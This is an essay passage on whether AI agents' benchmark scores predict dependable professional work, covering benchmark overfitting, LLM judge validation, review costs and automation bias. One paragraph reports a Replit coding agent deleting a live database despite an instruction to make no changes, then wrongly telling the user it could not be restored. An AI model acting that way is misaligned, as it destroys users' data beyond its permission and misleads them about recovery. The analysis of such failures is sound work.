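Companies often limit how much their agents do without human involvement. Pan, Arabzadeh and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring Agents in Production*, surveyed 306 people who build or run agents and studied 20 deployments in detail. In 68% of cases, the agent carried out at most ten steps before a person intervened, and 74% of the teams relied mainly on people to evaluate its output.

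Success in such a deployment therefore depends partly on the people around the agent. A bank whose staff check every reply before it goes out may report that its agent handles customers' queries well. Another bank that buys the same agent but skips the checks could get very different results. The limits may also have loosened since 2025, now that agents can work for longer.

Anthropic found a similar division of labour among its own staff. In August 2025 it surveyed 132 engineers and researchers, who said they used Claude in about 60% of their work. More than half said they could fully delegate at most 20% of their work. They still expected to supervise or check most of the work that involved Claude. These staff knew the model unusually well and worked mainly with code, which is easier to test than a memo or a report.

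### Failures that reached a court and a client

In the spring of 2025, lawyers for the plaintiff in *Lacey v. State Farm*, an insurance case in California, filed a brief with false citations. One lawyer had used three AI tools, CoCounsel, Westlaw Precision and Google Gemini, to help prepare an outline, and sent it to colleagues at another firm, K&L Gates, who worked it into the brief. They didn't know that the first lawyer had used AI, and nobody at either firm checked the citations.

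About nine of the 27 citations were wrong in some way, and at least two of the cases didn't exist. Michael Wilner, a retired judge who was overseeing part of the case, found the arguments persuasive and looked up the decisions. When he asked about the two he couldn't find, the lawyers filed a corrected brief that contained other invented material. Wilner ordered the firms to pay about $31,000 and wrote that he had almost relied on the false citations in his own order.

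The mistake was easier to miss because the outline passed from one firm to another. A lawyer who receives an outline from an experienced colleague will normally assume the colleague has read the cases. Here the colleague had assumed the tools were right, so each firm had a reason to think the checking was done.

The consultancy Deloitte lost part of its fee over a similar failure. Australia's Department of Employment and Workplace Relations paid it about A$440,000 to review a computer system that helps penalise jobseekers who miss their obligations. The report, which the department published in mid-2025, cited academic works that didn't exist and attributed a made-up quotation to a federal judge.

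Christopher Rudge, a legal academic at the University of Sydney, noticed that Deloitte's report credited a colleague with a book outside her field that he had never heard of. Neither Deloitte's review nor the department had caught this. The corrected version, published that autumn, disclosed that the team had used GPT-4o for part of the work, but didn't attribute the errors to the model. Deloitte agreed to repay the last instalment of its fee. The department said that the recommendations were unchanged, which may be true, but readers of the original couldn't tell which of its claims had real support.

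In both cases, the AI drafted text for people to use, and someone found the errors by looking for a source, which takes a few minutes. An agent that can act on its own may do so before anyone can check its work. In July 2025, Jason Lemkin, an entrepreneur, was building an application with a coding agent from the company Replit and had told it to make no further changes. The agent deleted a live database with records on more than 1,200 executives, then told him that he couldn't restore the data, but he tried anyway and recovered it.

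Lemkin discovered the deletion quickly, but only after it had happened. Ho had the same worry about the publish button in February. For actions like these, either a person must approve them before the agent acts or the software must make them reversible.

### Why cases and usage figures give no error rate

Such cases prove that a kind of failure can happen in a well-known firm with experienced staff. They don't show how often it happens, because nobody knows how many briefs and reports people prepared with AI over the same period, or how many contained unnoticed errors.

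Legal researcher Damien Charlotin's public database of court decisions that deal with material invented by AI had passed 500 cases by the end of 2025. Courts are unusually likely to expose false citations because opposing lawyers have a strong incentive to check them. An internal strategy paper may have no reader with that incentive, so a lack of known cases in consulting or marketing is weak evidence that errors are rare there.

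The number of cases can also rise while AI becomes more reliable. If lawyers use AI for ten times as many filings and the share with false citations falls by half, courts will see five times as many filings with false citations. To measure the rate of serious errors, an organisation would have to choose deliverables at random and check each thoroughly, including those that nobody has complained about. If it checked 300 and found no serious errors, it could be about 95% confident that the rate was below 1%.

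Usage figures measure how much work people do with AI, but not whether that work is right. High usage is some evidence that people find a tool worthwhile, since they would probably abandon one that kept making embarrassing mistakes. But users can misjudge a tool. The programmers in METR's first trial thought AI was speeding them up when it was slowing them down, and the lawyers in the State Farm case would have counted as satisfied users until Wilner checked their citations and found errors.

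## How far benchmark scores predict dependable work

Few organisations will check hundreds of an agent's deliverables before deciding whether to rely on it, so many go by published scores. A score measures how well an agent did on particular tasks with a particular scaffold and grader. It predicts performance on ordinary work well only if the agent would do about as well on other tasks, with other software and for a more demanding reader.

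### Epoch AI's review of economic-value benchmarks

In their February 2026 review, Brand and Burnham examined what scores on GDPval, APEX-Agents and the Remote Labor Index could predict. In all three tests, the agent gets one request, works alone and hands in one set of files. Nobody changes the brief after seeing a draft, and the agent doesn't have to consider a company's policies or strategy. The task creators also removed confidential and personal details, which may have made the data simpler than real data.

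Brand and Burnham expected agents to become more useful as their scores rose. But they argued that even very high scores wouldn't mean agents could take over whole jobs, because the benchmark tasks are too self-contained. They predicted a change like the one coding agents brought to programming, with people spending less time carrying out tasks and more time planning, delegating and checking.

Giving agents a tidy package of files makes the Remote Labor Index less realistic, but not as much as it does GDPval, because freelancers often do get such a package from clients who explain little else. The review also predicted that agents would take longest to master the Remote Labor Index, and so far that has been correct. The best agent completes about 21% of its projects, while the best scores on current versions of the other two tests are above 80%.

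### Which occupations the tests cover

A benchmark score is also weak evidence about work the benchmark leaves out. *How Well Does Agent Development Reflect Real-World Work?* (Wang, Vijayvargiya and colleagues, 2026) compared 43 benchmarks, containing 72,342 tasks, with the 1,016 American occupations in O\*NET. Many tasks within a benchmark were similar, so the researchers sampled the large benchmarks in batches of five tasks until further batches added little new, which left 10,288 tasks. GPT-5 then matched each task to fields of work and to general skills, such as getting information. Two people checked 90 of the tasks and agreed with the model about 90% of the time.

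The tasks were overwhelmingly about computing and mathematics, a field that accounts for 7.6% of American employment. Management accounted for 1.4% of the matched examples and law for 0.3%, although the researchers classed 88% of management work and 70% of legal work as digital. Most tasks required skills such as finding information and working with computers, and very few involved dealing with other people. The researchers suspect that benchmark designers choose tasks that are easy to specify and check automatically.

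These shares count tasks, so a large coding benchmark outweighs a small but influential one like GDPval. The figure for law, about 58 of 19,179 examples, is also out of date, because Harvey's full legal benchmark, released in May 2026, has 1,749 tasks. The shortage of tasks that involve other people is harder to fix, because a grader can check a spreadsheet much more easily than a negotiation between two departments.

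### Mercor's private GDPval tasks

Models may have trained on public tasks, so a private set is a useful check. Mercor has written 132 private tasks in the style of GDPval and compares agents' scores on them with their scores on 213 of GDPval's public tasks. The first five rows below come from Mercor's earlier leaderboard, and the rest come from its late-2026 leaderboard.

| Model | Public tasks | Private tasks | Drop in points |
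|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5 | 78.6% | 65.3% | 13.3 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 85.6% | 62.9% | 22.7 |
| Grok 4.6 | 86.0% | 61.8% | 24.2 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 84.5% | 58.9% | 25.6 |
| Gemini 3.7 Flash | 85.2% | 57.8% | 27.4 |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 85.9% | 76.4% | 9.5 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 88.3% | 75.8% | 12.5 |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 86.5% | 70.9% | 15.6 |
| Muse Wonder | 87.0% | 70.0% | 17.0 |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 86.6% | 68.7% | 17.9 |

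These drops could be due to overfitting, in which a model learns a particular test better than the skill behind it. But an agent would also lose points if Mercor graded the private tasks more strictly or made them harder.

In *Benchmarking methodology*, Mercor explains how it grades the public tasks. Each agent attempts every task four times in a scaffold called Stirrup, Gemini 3 Flash grades the results, and the score is the average over all attempts. No professional compares the agent's work with another professional's, so Opus 5's score of 85.6% isn't comparable with the 83.0% win-or-tie rate that OpenAI reported for GPT-5.4. Mercor doesn't explain how it grades the private tasks.

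The way a test is built and scored can greatly change the result. Fable 5.1 scored 68.7% on Mercor's private tasks but 15.8% on another set modelled on GDPval, Snorkel AI's *GDPval+ off-the-shelf dataset for real-world professional tasks*. Snorkel AI reports pass@1, a stricter measure than an average score. Training on the test could not plausibly explain all of the 71-point gap between Fable 5.1's Snorkel AI score and its public GDPval score.

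The private tasks may well be harder, too. Mercor has extended other benchmarks in the same way, and models scored higher on some of its versions and lower on others. On Humanity's Last Exam, a set of academic questions, Opus 5 scored 52.0% on the public questions and 61.0% on Mercor's. On Terminal-Bench, where agents work by typing commands, Opus 5.5 scored 83.5% on the public tasks and 47.5% on Mercor's. Mercor evidently doesn't match its new tasks to the difficulty of the old ones. *Off-the-shelf data*, Mercor's catalogue of datasets for sale, describes the Terminal-Bench expansion as "built to stay hard as models improve".

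The pattern of drops also doesn't show whether harder tasks or overfitting caused them. Opus 5 was 7.0 points ahead of Fable 5 on the public tasks and 2.4 points behind on the private ones, which is hard to explain by difficulty alone. But Fable 5's public score was unusually low. The other four models on the earlier leaderboard scored between 84.5% and 86.0% on the public tasks, so something may have held Fable 5 back. Those four dropped by similar amounts on the private tasks, as they would if those tasks were harder or if all four had overfitted about equally.

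Mercor could separate these explanations by testing a model whose training ended before OpenAI published the tasks in October 2025. Suppose such a model dropped from 60% to 42%. It couldn't have seen the public tasks, so the 18-point drop would have to come from difficulty or grading. If those factors lowered Opus 5's score by the same amount, overfitting could account for only about 5 points of its drop.

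SWE-bench Verified, a public set of programming problems from 2023, gives a stronger hint of overfitting. Fable 5 scored 95.9% on it and GPT-5.6 Terra 77.8%, but both scored 78.7% on Mercor's new problems. If the new problems were just harder, Terra's score should have fallen too. There are only 50 new problems, so each model's score on them has a standard error of about 6 points, and chance could explain part of this pattern.

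Whatever caused the drops on GDPval, scores on the public tasks no longer distinguish between good agents. Gemini 3.7 Flash and Gemini 4 Argon are 0.7 points apart on the public tasks and 18.6 points apart on the private ones, so a company choosing between them would learn almost nothing from the public scores.

Mercor has a commercial interest in these results because it sells training tasks, including a GDPval dataset. These sales also make the private scores harder to interpret, since a model trained on such tasks may have learned what Mercor's experts look for.

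### Training for the test and reporting the score

A developer can raise a model's benchmark scores without using any test questions. *OfficeTown* (Wei, Ying and colleagues, 2026) simulated organisations whose staff delegate work to agents, and trained a small model, Qwen3.5-9B, on the resulting assignments. The model's score rose from 65.8% to 73.7% on 79 GDPval tasks, from 9.4% to 19.4% on APEX-Agents, and from 40.4% to 51.5% on JobBench's easy set.

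Some of this must be real improvement, because the model also gained 21 points on Terminal-Bench, which has little to do with office work. It had probably become better at using tools and finishing what it started. The training made it better at several professional tests, but it was still far from dependable, completing only 4.7% of the tasks in OfficeTown's own benchmark, up from 1.5%.

Many of the best-known scores come from developers, who choose the scaffold and settings and decide which results to publish. The scores can still be accurate. OpenAI's first GDPval results ranked a rival's model first, and its HealthBench Professional, a test for medical work, uses examples that OpenAI picked because they were hard for its own models. Selective comparison is a more common problem than inaccurate scores. For example, Meta promoted its JobBench score in a table that left out the top-scoring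 model.

### Reasons the scores may be too low

A poor scaffold can make a model seem much less capable than it is. Wei and colleagues ran DeepSeek-V4-Flash on the same 406 office tasks in three scaffolds. It averaged 61.9% in their own, 48.6% in Pi and 40.7% in OpenCode. This 21-point range is much larger than the differences on JobBench, although the researchers presumably designed their scaffold for such tasks. Brand and Burnham suspected a similar problem in the original APEX-Agents, which gave agents 79 tools, many of them for things the agents could do by writing ordinary Python code.

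Limits on time or steps can also change the ranking. On the office tasks, GPT-6 Astra needed 16 turns to reach an average of 40%, and Kimi-K2.5 needed 42. With a limit of 24 turns, Kimi would have scored far worse than it did with 48.

Agents also lose points when a test lacks the software a professional would use, as on the Remote Labor Index, or when safety filters intervene, as on GDPx. But a score that understates what a model can do may still accurately predict the performance a firm will get, for example if the firm's security rules allow only a basic scaffold.

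Faulty rubrics, such as the JobBench criterion that requires the wrong Hartford flags, penalise good work in any scaffold. In *PPT-Eval* (2026), a test of PowerPoint skills, researchers checked their rubrics by having people make two to four versions of the same slides for each of 30 tasks. Some versions were perfect, some had small faults, and others completed little or none of the task. A sound rubric should give full marks to a perfect version and zero to one that completes none of the task. This check catches errors that rereading a rubric might miss, and it doesn't require an agent.

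### Professionals graded by the same rules

Without a human score, readers tend to treat 100% as the professional standard. Wang, Zhou and colleagues (2026) tested this assumption in *FinProBench*, using documents that Chinese finance professionals had written at work. On 20 tasks, four LLM judges graded these documents and three agents' versions against the same rubrics. The researchers derived the rubrics from other documents of the same type to avoid favouring the professionals.

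| Source of the deliverable | Tasks won (of 20) | Average score | Margin of error (95%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Professionals | 8 | 73.7 | ±5.2 |
| Codex | 3 | 70.3 | ±5.9 |
| Qoder | 2 | 70.2 | ±4.6 |
| Claude Code | 7 | 69.6 | ±7.0 |

Work by real professionals lost more than a quarter of the points on this test. An agent that scores 70 is therefore 30 points below a perfect score but about 4 below the professionals, a difference small enough to be due to chance. The professionals scored higher on data accuracy, compliance and presentation, while Qoder scored higher on depth of analysis and disclosure of risks.

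The comparison has weaknesses in both directions. The professionals probably never saw the tasks' instructions, since their documents already existed, and this would have lowered their scores. But no practitioner checked the judges' verdicts, so the judges may have missed errors that a finance professional would consider serious.

The same project shows how a rubric can make scores too high. In 27 specialised roles, rubrics that a language model wrote from the request alone covered 78.0% of the standards found in real documents, while rubrics based on professionals' documents covered 99.1%. An agent could get full marks on a rubric written from the request alone and still break an unwritten rule that everyone in the job knows.

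*AppSci-Bench* (2026) tests agents on building other AI agents for a simulated business user. Two people also attempted each task. They had about four hours, could question the simulated user, and could use Claude Code with Opus 4.8. The benchmark's own agent, also running Opus 4.8, did worse than the better of the two people on most tasks. The people's real advantage may have been larger, because the comparison included only the agent's successful builds. Comparing a person using AI with AI alone is closer to the choice most offices face than comparing people with machines.

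Barton's accounting trial had the opposite result, with Opus 5 far ahead of the junior accountants. Since human scores vary this much between tests, nobody can guess what professionals would have scored on JobBench or APEX-Agents. Leaderboards may also leave out human scores that do exist. HealthBench Professional includes physicians' answers as a baseline, but Mercor omits them from its version.

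### Checking LLM judges against people

Researchers validate an LLM judge by comparing its verdicts with someone else's. Li and colleagues compared JobBench's judge only with another model, whose overall scores were within 0.7 points. But two judges can come that close even if they disagree about every single deliverable. In this invented example, two judges and a lawyer decide whether four memos are acceptable:

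| Memo | Judge A | Judge B | Lawyer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Pass | Fail | Pass |
| 2 | Pass | Fail | Fail |
| 3 | Fail | Pass | Pass |
| 4 | Fail | Pass | Fail |

All three pass half the memos, so their averages are identical. Yet the judges disagree on every memo, and each agrees with the lawyer no more often than a coin would. If a is the number of deliverables that only judge A passes, b the number that only judge B passes, and N the total, then

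difference in pass rates = (a − b) ÷ N

A small difference shows that a and b are about equal, but both could be large. The averages may still be good enough to rank agents, but they don't help a lawyer who needs to know whether a particular memo is safe to send.

Models can also agree because they share a blind spot. In *A Two-Phase Stability Study of LLM Judges and Bar Council Examiners* (Akarajaradwong, 2026), three trained examiners and 26 language models graded the same 15 answers to the Thai bar exam. All 29 gave similar marks to ten of the answers. On the other five, the examiners disagreed about how to mark a correct conclusion that leaves out a decisive statute, a case the rubric didn't cover. Two gave marks of 6 to 8, and the third gave 1 or 2. None of the 26 models took the stricter view, so a firm whose senior partner holds that view would get no warning from any of them.

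Making the rubric clearer may not solve this. *Agreement Without Alignment* (2026) reports that clarifying rubrics made LLM judges agree more with one another but not more with people. Precise criteria like JobBench's help keep scores stable, but a professional might still reject an LLM judge's verdicts.

Comparing a judge with experts on each criterion is more informative. Researchers often report Cohen's kappa, which, like Krippendorff's alpha, corrects for agreement by chance:

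κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) ÷ (1 − chance agreement)

In *LexRubric* (2026), an LLM judge agreed with legal experts on 79.4% of criteria, for a κ of 0.589. These figures imply that chance alone would produce about 50% agreement. *PRBench* (2025), which covers law and finance, suggests that some of this disagreement arises because experts themselves often differ about whether an answer meets a criterion. Its judge agreed with experts about as well as two experts agreed with each other, with κ values of 0.603 and 0.589 respectively.

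Researchers can't assume that a judge that is too strict on one test will be too strict on another. *Beyond Case Law* (2026) reports 88.3% agreement between a judge and human raters on legal questions. The judge rejected 15% of the answers that the raters considered correct and accepted only 3% of those they considered wrong, so it marked 62% of answers correct, compared with the raters' 72%. Poeltl and colleagues found the opposite on financial spreadsheets, where their judge was more likely to miss a real mistake than to report a false one.

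A judge may also be reliable on people's work but not on AI's. In *BenGER* (2026), a study of German legal reasoning, the judge's average mark was within 0.01 points of the human reviewers' average, although the reviewers' own marks for the same answer were typically 23.9 points apart. The researchers then tested whether the judge could stand in for an expert. GPT-5.4-mini passed on answers written by people but failed on answers written by AI. Agent benchmarks grade only AI-written work, so checking a judge only on human work isn't enough.

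GDPval's main results avoid the problem because Patwardhan and colleagues had professionals compare the deliverables. For APEX-Agents, Mercor tuned its latest judge with 1,407 criteria that its research team had graded by hand. This is better than comparing two models, but a judge that agrees with Mercor's researchers might not agree with a banker who has to present the figures to a client.

### What a test of dependability would need

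Suppose a law firm wants to rely on an agent for settlement memos like the one for the six holiday rentals in Millbrook. JobBench's main set has only one task for lawyers, so no score on it could show that the agent writes such memos dependably. The firm would need to test the agent on many different settlement memos, because repeated attempts at one memo would show only whether the agent is consistent on that memo.

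As a rough guide, the firm would need 59 memos without a failure to be 95% confident that the agent succeeds more than 95% of the time. An agent with a true success rate of 95% has only about a 5% chance of completing 59 tasks in a row (0.95⁵⁹). If one memo failed, the firm would need 93 in total. APEX-Agents 1.1 has 240 tasks, but they cover many kinds of work in three professions.

The firm also has to define failure in a way that reflects the harm. For the memo, the words "with prejudice" would be critical, but a missing contrast with another town's ordinance would not. Wei and colleagues had experts rate how important each criterion in their office tasks was. On average, GPT-6 Astra satisfied 88.8% of the critical requirements by weight, but it missed at least one of them in 20.8% of tasks. An agent with a higher average score can also complete fewer tasks. GPT-5.6 Terra averaged 76.1%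 and Claude Opus 5.5 averaged 67.5%, but Terra completed 39.4% of the tasks and Opus completed 50.7%.

The tasks should come from recent files that no developer could have trained on and include the old emails and irrelevant documents that the firm's lawyers have to deal with. A few of the firm's lawyers should write some of the memos under the same conditions, and colleagues should grade all the memos without knowing who wrote each one. If the firm uses an LLM judge, lawyers should check its verdicts on individual AI-written memos, including those it passed.

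If the agent fails this test, it may still be dependable on smaller parts of the work. Wang, Vijayvargiya and colleagues define an agent's level of autonomy as the largest number of steps at which its success rate stays above a threshold the user chooses. The firm might find that the agent can't write the whole memo but reliably calculates the fines and compares the three jurisdictions' rules. That result would apply only to the model and scaffold the firm tested, so it would have to repeat at least part of the test after an update to either.

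## When checking makes an imperfect agent worth using

A law firm that has tested an agent on its own memos knows roughly how often the result is good enough to send. To decide whether to use the agent, it also needs to know how long lawyers take to check a memo, how many bad memos they miss, and how much the checking and the missed memos cost.

Let H be the time a professional needs to do a task by hand, v the time needed to check the agent's version, and p the chance that this version is acceptable. If the professional catches every failure and redoes those tasks by hand, the expected time per task is

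v + (1 − p)H

Delegation saves time on average when v, the time needed to check the agent's work, is less than pH, where p is the probability that the work is acceptable and H is the time the task takes by hand. Suppose a task takes four hours by hand and one hour to check, and 65% of the agent's versions are acceptable. If the professional redoes the rejected versions by hand, the expected time is 1 + 0.35 × 4 = 2.4 hours, a saving of 1.6 hours. This ignores the agent's fees and any waiting time.

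The 65% here is a share of deliverables, whereas the figure from Epoch AI's trial is a share of rubric items. No deliverable in that trial was acceptable as it stood, so p was about zero. By this formula, checking those deliverables would only have added to the work, although repairing a flawed draft can be quicker than starting again.

### What missed errors cost

Now suppose the reviewer misses 10% of the bad versions, and each one that gets out costs the equivalent of 40 hours. The expected loss is 0.35 × 0.10 × 40 = 1.4 hours per task, which wipes out nearly all of the 1.6 hours saved. Strictly, nobody redoes the tasks whose failures go unnoticed, so about 0.3 hours of the saving survives. If m is the share of bad versions that the reviewer misses and C is the cost of each, then

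net saving = pH − v − (1 − p) × m × (C − H)

The table gives the net saving in hours for the same task, with different agents and reviewers.

| Bad versions missed | p = 65% | p = 90% | p = 99% |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1.6 | 2.6 | 3.0 |
| 10% | 0.3 | 2.2 | 2.9 |
| 30% | −2.2 | 1.5 | 2.9 |
| 70% | −7.2 | 0.1 | 2.7 |

With the weakest agent, delegation stops being worthwhile once the reviewer misses about 13% of bad versions. With the strongest, even a careless reviewer does little damage on average. But an average doesn't show how large a single loss could be, so a firm that couldn't survive a large one shouldn't rely on this table alone.

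### GDPval's estimates of time and cost

Patwardhan and colleagues did a similar calculation for GDPval's public tasks. Doing a task by hand took a professional 404 minutes on average and cost $361 in wages, while reviewing a deliverable took 109 minutes and cost $86. The researchers counted a model's version as acceptable only if the grader preferred it to the professional's. Otherwise, the professional did the whole task by hand.

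| Model | Win rate | Speed-up, one try | Speed-up, repeated tries |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 12.5% | 0.87× | 0.46× |
| o4-mini | 29.1% | 1.02× | 1.06× |
| o3 | 35.2% | 1.08× | 1.28× |
| GPT-5 | 39.0% | 1.12× | 1.39× |

GPT-4o would have slowed professionals down, because its drafts saved about 50 minutes of work on average (12.5% of 404 minutes) but took 109 minutes to review. GPT-5 saved about 44 minutes per task overall with one try. It cut the cost of the work by a factor of 1.18 with one try and 1.63 with repeated tries. GPT-5 alone was 90 times faster than a professional, but reviewing and redoing its work used up nearly all of that advantage.

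The figures for repeated tries assume each new draft is as likely to succeed as the last. In practice, an agent that fails a task often fails it again, as repeated attempts on APEX-Agents showed. But a professional would also improve the request after a bad draft and get quicker at reviewing, as Patwardhan and colleagues point out.

The assumption that every losing draft needs a full redo is also harsh. In *Counting the Bandages*, Lijo (2026) varied the time needed to fix a failed draft from zero to that of a complete redo, and found that GPT-5's speed-up could range from 1.12 to 3.56 times. Even an instant and perfect agent couldn't make this way of working more than about 3.7 times faster, because reviewing a draft takes 27% as long as doing the task.

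Newer agents are closer to that limit. If GPT-5.4 takes as long as GPT-5, and its 83% win-or-tie rate is used for p, the speed-up would be about 2.2 times. At that point, halving the review time would save more time than improving the agent further.

GDPval's 109-minute review time is only a rough guide to how long ordinary review takes. The graders were comparing two or more deliverables, which takes longer than reading one, but a second version makes omissions easier to spot. The calculation also assumes that reviewers miss nothing, and Patwardhan and colleagues acknowledge that it leaves out the consequences of catastrophic mistakes.

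### How many errors reviewers catch

Most of the evidence on reviewers comes from medicine. In a 2025 study by Biro and colleagues, doctors reviewed AI-drafted messages to patients that contained planted errors. The doctors caught only about a quarter to a third of the errors, according to *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence* (2026). If a professional reviewing the four-hour task did equally badly, the agent would need to be right about 90% of the time to break even.

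A randomised trial in Pakistan, *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*, tested whether training helps. In the summer of 2025, 44 doctors diagnosed six written cases in 75 minutes. All of them had taken a 20-hour course on using AI critically. They could consult GPT-4o's recommendations, and about 70% did, according to NEJM Clinician. For half of the doctors, the researchers had put deliberate errors into three of the six recommendations.

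Those doctors scored 73.3% for diagnostic reasoning, while the doctors with error-free advice scored 84.9%. After adjustment, the difference was 14.0 points. The scores cover all six cases, so if the errors affected only the three cases with flawed advice, the loss on those was about 28 points. The trial had no group without AI, so it shows the harm done by bad advice but not whether these doctors would have done better alone.

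Checking can work much better than this. *For the record*, a review of AI-written clinical notes, reports that human checking cut clinically significant errors in speech-recognition notes from 63.6% to 7.8%. About one error in eight remained, which is close to the break-even point for the weakest agent in the table. Doctors can check such notes against their own memory of the visit, whereas a partner reviewing a memo about a file that only the agent has read has nothing to compare it with.

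*Large Language Model Assistant for Emergency Department Discharge Documentation* shows the same advantage in a smaller test of AI-drafted discharge notes. One of 50 drafts recorded a splint and a dressing that nobody had applied. Five of the six doctors removed the false entry, and the one who left it in was the least experienced.

There is less evidence for office work. In *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans* (2026), people judged AI-written plans and drafts for knowledge-work projects, and were generally less accurate on projects with planted errors than on error-free ones. A reviewer who approves nearly everything will look accurate as long as most drafts are good, so a firm that wants to know its own m has to plant some errors and count how many its reviewers catch.

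### Time pressure and growing confidence

Evidence is mixed on whether hurried reviewers trust AI more. Shaw and Nave, of the Wharton School, gave members of the public short reasoning puzzles with a tempting wrong answer, and an AI assistant secretly set to be right on some puzzles and wrong on others. In their first experiment, people who consulted the assistant followed its wrong answers about 80% of the time. When it was set to be wrong, participants given the assistant got 31.5% of the puzzles right, compared with 45.8% for people without AI.

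In a second experiment with 485 people, some had only 30 seconds per puzzle. The time limit hurt performance across the board, and overall accuracy with the assistant available fell from 51.9% to 38.9%. But people followed wrong advice about equally often with the limit (72.3%) and without it (74.6%). *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026), a study of AI-assisted pathology, also found that time pressure didn't make people give in to wrong suggestions more often, though giving in hurt their performance more.

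In an experiment reported in the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), 2,784 people working on an annotation task also corrected the AI less often when correcting took extra work. These experiments may understate the problem in an office, where deadlines last for weeks rather than 30 seconds and fixing a memo takes more than a click.

Shaw and Nave found that the share of wrong advice people rejected rose from 20.0% to 42.3% when they were paid for each correct answer and told immediately whether they were right. Offices can pay people for correct answers too, but they usually can't give immediate feedback, because nobody has an answer key for a new memo.

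Confidence also tends to grow with use. In the first experiment, access to the assistant raised people's confidence in their answers from 65.3% to 77.0%, although about half of its answers were wrong. *Augmentation or erosion?* describes an older experiment in which 27 radiologists read 50 mammograms with what they thought were an AI's suggestions. The first ten suggestions were all correct, to build trust. When later ones were wrong, accuracy fell from 82.3% to 45.5% among the most experienced radiologists and from 79.7% to 19.8% among the least experienced.

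Users of coding agents loosen their supervision in a similar way. The Decoder's *AI agents are thriving in software development but barely exist anywhere else* covers a February 2026 study by Anthropic. New users let Claude Code work without approving each action in about 20% of sessions, and experienced users did so more often. This may be sensible if the agent has proved reliable, and the product improved over the same period.

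Lijo calculated when less checking is justified. If a reviewer needs five minutes on average to find an error, a repair takes ten minutes, and an uncaught error wastes ten hours, checking is worthwhile until fewer than about 0.85% of drafts contain an error (5 ÷ 590). To be 95% confident that an agent's error rate is that low, someone would have to check about 352 of its drafts and find no errors. In the same model, a better agent doesn't reduce the number of uncaught errors until its error rate falls to that level, because a sensible reviewer checks less as the agent improves.

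Overconfidence in the agent leads to large losses in this model, and Lijo tested the idea on an AI reviewer, Claude Sonnet 5.5. The reviewer checked briefs that each had nine figures from company filings, and 30% of the briefs contained a wrong figure. When told the true rate, it let no errors through. When told the rate was 3%, it made no checks on 29 of 40 briefs, and 22.5% of the briefs went out with a wrong figure. Using the times stated in its instructions, it saved 21 minutes of checking per brief but lost 135 minutes to errors. People may behave differently, but a manager who has read only a vendor's accuracy figure is in much the same position.

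### Using AI to check AI

If people miss so much, a second AI system could do some of the checking. Litvak (2026), in *How Well Does AI Peer Review Work?*, planted 100 errors in ten psychology papers. The best system found 71 and the worst found 30, but all the systems together found 93, so using several different systems can catch many more errors than using one. The seven errors they all missed were omissions, where Litvak had deleted information from a paper.

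Litvak didn't count false alarms, which also take up a reviewer's time. In *Who Checks the Citations?*, Liu, Stammbach and Henderson (2026) tested AI systems on excerpts from legal briefs with planted citation errors. GPT-5 found 84.4% of the errors, but only about 41% of its warnings were right (calculated from its F1 score of 55.0%, which combines the two rates). A lawyer would still have to look up every citation it flagged, though this is quicker than looking up all of them.

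### Professionals make mistakes too

The worked case unfairly counts every error that checking misses against the agent while assuming that professionals make none. Managers review their staff's work because professionals make mistakes too. Patwardhan and colleagues note that their estimates leave out the time this review takes and the chance that the professional's version is unsatisfactory.

Suppose professionals working by hand make a 40-hour mistake in 2% of tasks. The four-hour task then takes an average of 4.8 hours, including mistakes. With the 65% agent and a reviewer who misses 10% of its failures, the total is about 3.9 hours, including mistakes in the tasks that the professional redoes. The saving from using the same agent therefore grows from about 20 minutes to nearly an hour.

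Human error rates can be much higher than 2%. In the emergency department, AI drafts left out six items that reviewers thought should be there. Of the notes that doctors had written by hand for the same patients, 58% left out the same item. This suggests either that the items weren't very important or that doctors often miss them too. Either way, counting the six omissions against the AI alone would be misleading.

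The comparison doesn't always favour AI. Lijo reanalysed an experiment by Dell'Acqua and colleagues, in which consultants did a business task chosen to be beyond GPT-4. Without AI, they were right 84.5% of the time and took 37.7 minutes. With AI and some training in using it, they were right only 60.0% of the time but took 26.2 minutes. AI therefore saved 11.5 minutes per task but added 24.5 wrong answers per hundred tasks, so it saved time overall only if correcting a wrong answer took less than about 47 minutes. GPT-4 is long out of date, but dividing the time saved by the increase in the error rate gives the same break-even point for any agent, provided someone has measured the errors that remain after review both with and without AI.

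### Shared errors and the person who signs

An agent can have the same error rate as human advisers but carry a different risk. A thousand tax advisers will mostly forget different things, while an agent can repeat one omission for everyone who asks a similar question. Astra, for example, left out Anna's sale deadline in all five attempts. If a thousand advisers each serve one client and each have an independent 1% chance of a serious error, about ten clients will be harmed. If all thousand clients instead rely on one agent that has a 1% chance of being wrong about a rule that affects them all, the expected number is still ten, but there is a 99% chance that no one is harmed and a 1% chance that all thousand are.

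A developer who learns of a shared error can correct it for everybody, but rare errors are easy to overlook. *Flow-by-Flow* (2026) cites a study in which 1.47% of AI-written clinical summaries contained something invented and 3.45% left something out. At those rates, a doctor might read dozens of summaries without seeing either problem, while a hospital that produces 10,000 would have about 147 with inventions and 345 with omissions.

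The person who signs the work is responsible for its errors, whoever made them. In Formal Opinion 512, the American Bar Association tells lawyers to understand an AI tool's limits and to check its work as thoroughly as the tool and the task require. New York's court rules, in force since June 2026, include a model rule that judges can adopt. Under that rule, a signature certifies that the signer has carefully reviewed the AI-assisted filing. Courts may sanction signers who haven't. Lawyers used to plead that they didn't know AI could invent cases, but *When AI output tips to bad but nobody notices* (2026) argues that official guidance since 2024 has greatly weakened this defence.

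Williams (2026), in *From Process to Evidence*, objects that nobody can yet make the judgment these rules require. Proportionate checking requires knowing how often a tool fails at a given task, how badly it fails, and how likely a reviewer is to notice, and no one has collected this evidence for legal AI. In the formula, this means lawyers have to choose v without knowing p, m or C.

The formula also adds up hours regardless of who saves or loses them. A firm may save 1.6 hours on a memo while the client bears most of a 40-hour loss. Liability shifts some of that loss back to the firm, which is a good reason to keep a named person responsible even when agents make fewer mistakes than people do.

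### A chart, a reconciliation and a settlement

A simple chart is the easiest of the three to delegate. If it takes two hours to make and ten minutes to compare with the source data, delegation saves time if more than about 8% of the agent's charts are acceptable (10 ÷ 120). The reviewer can see the labels, recalculate a few points and reject a bad chart at once. Neither this check nor making the chart by hand would show whether the source data are right.

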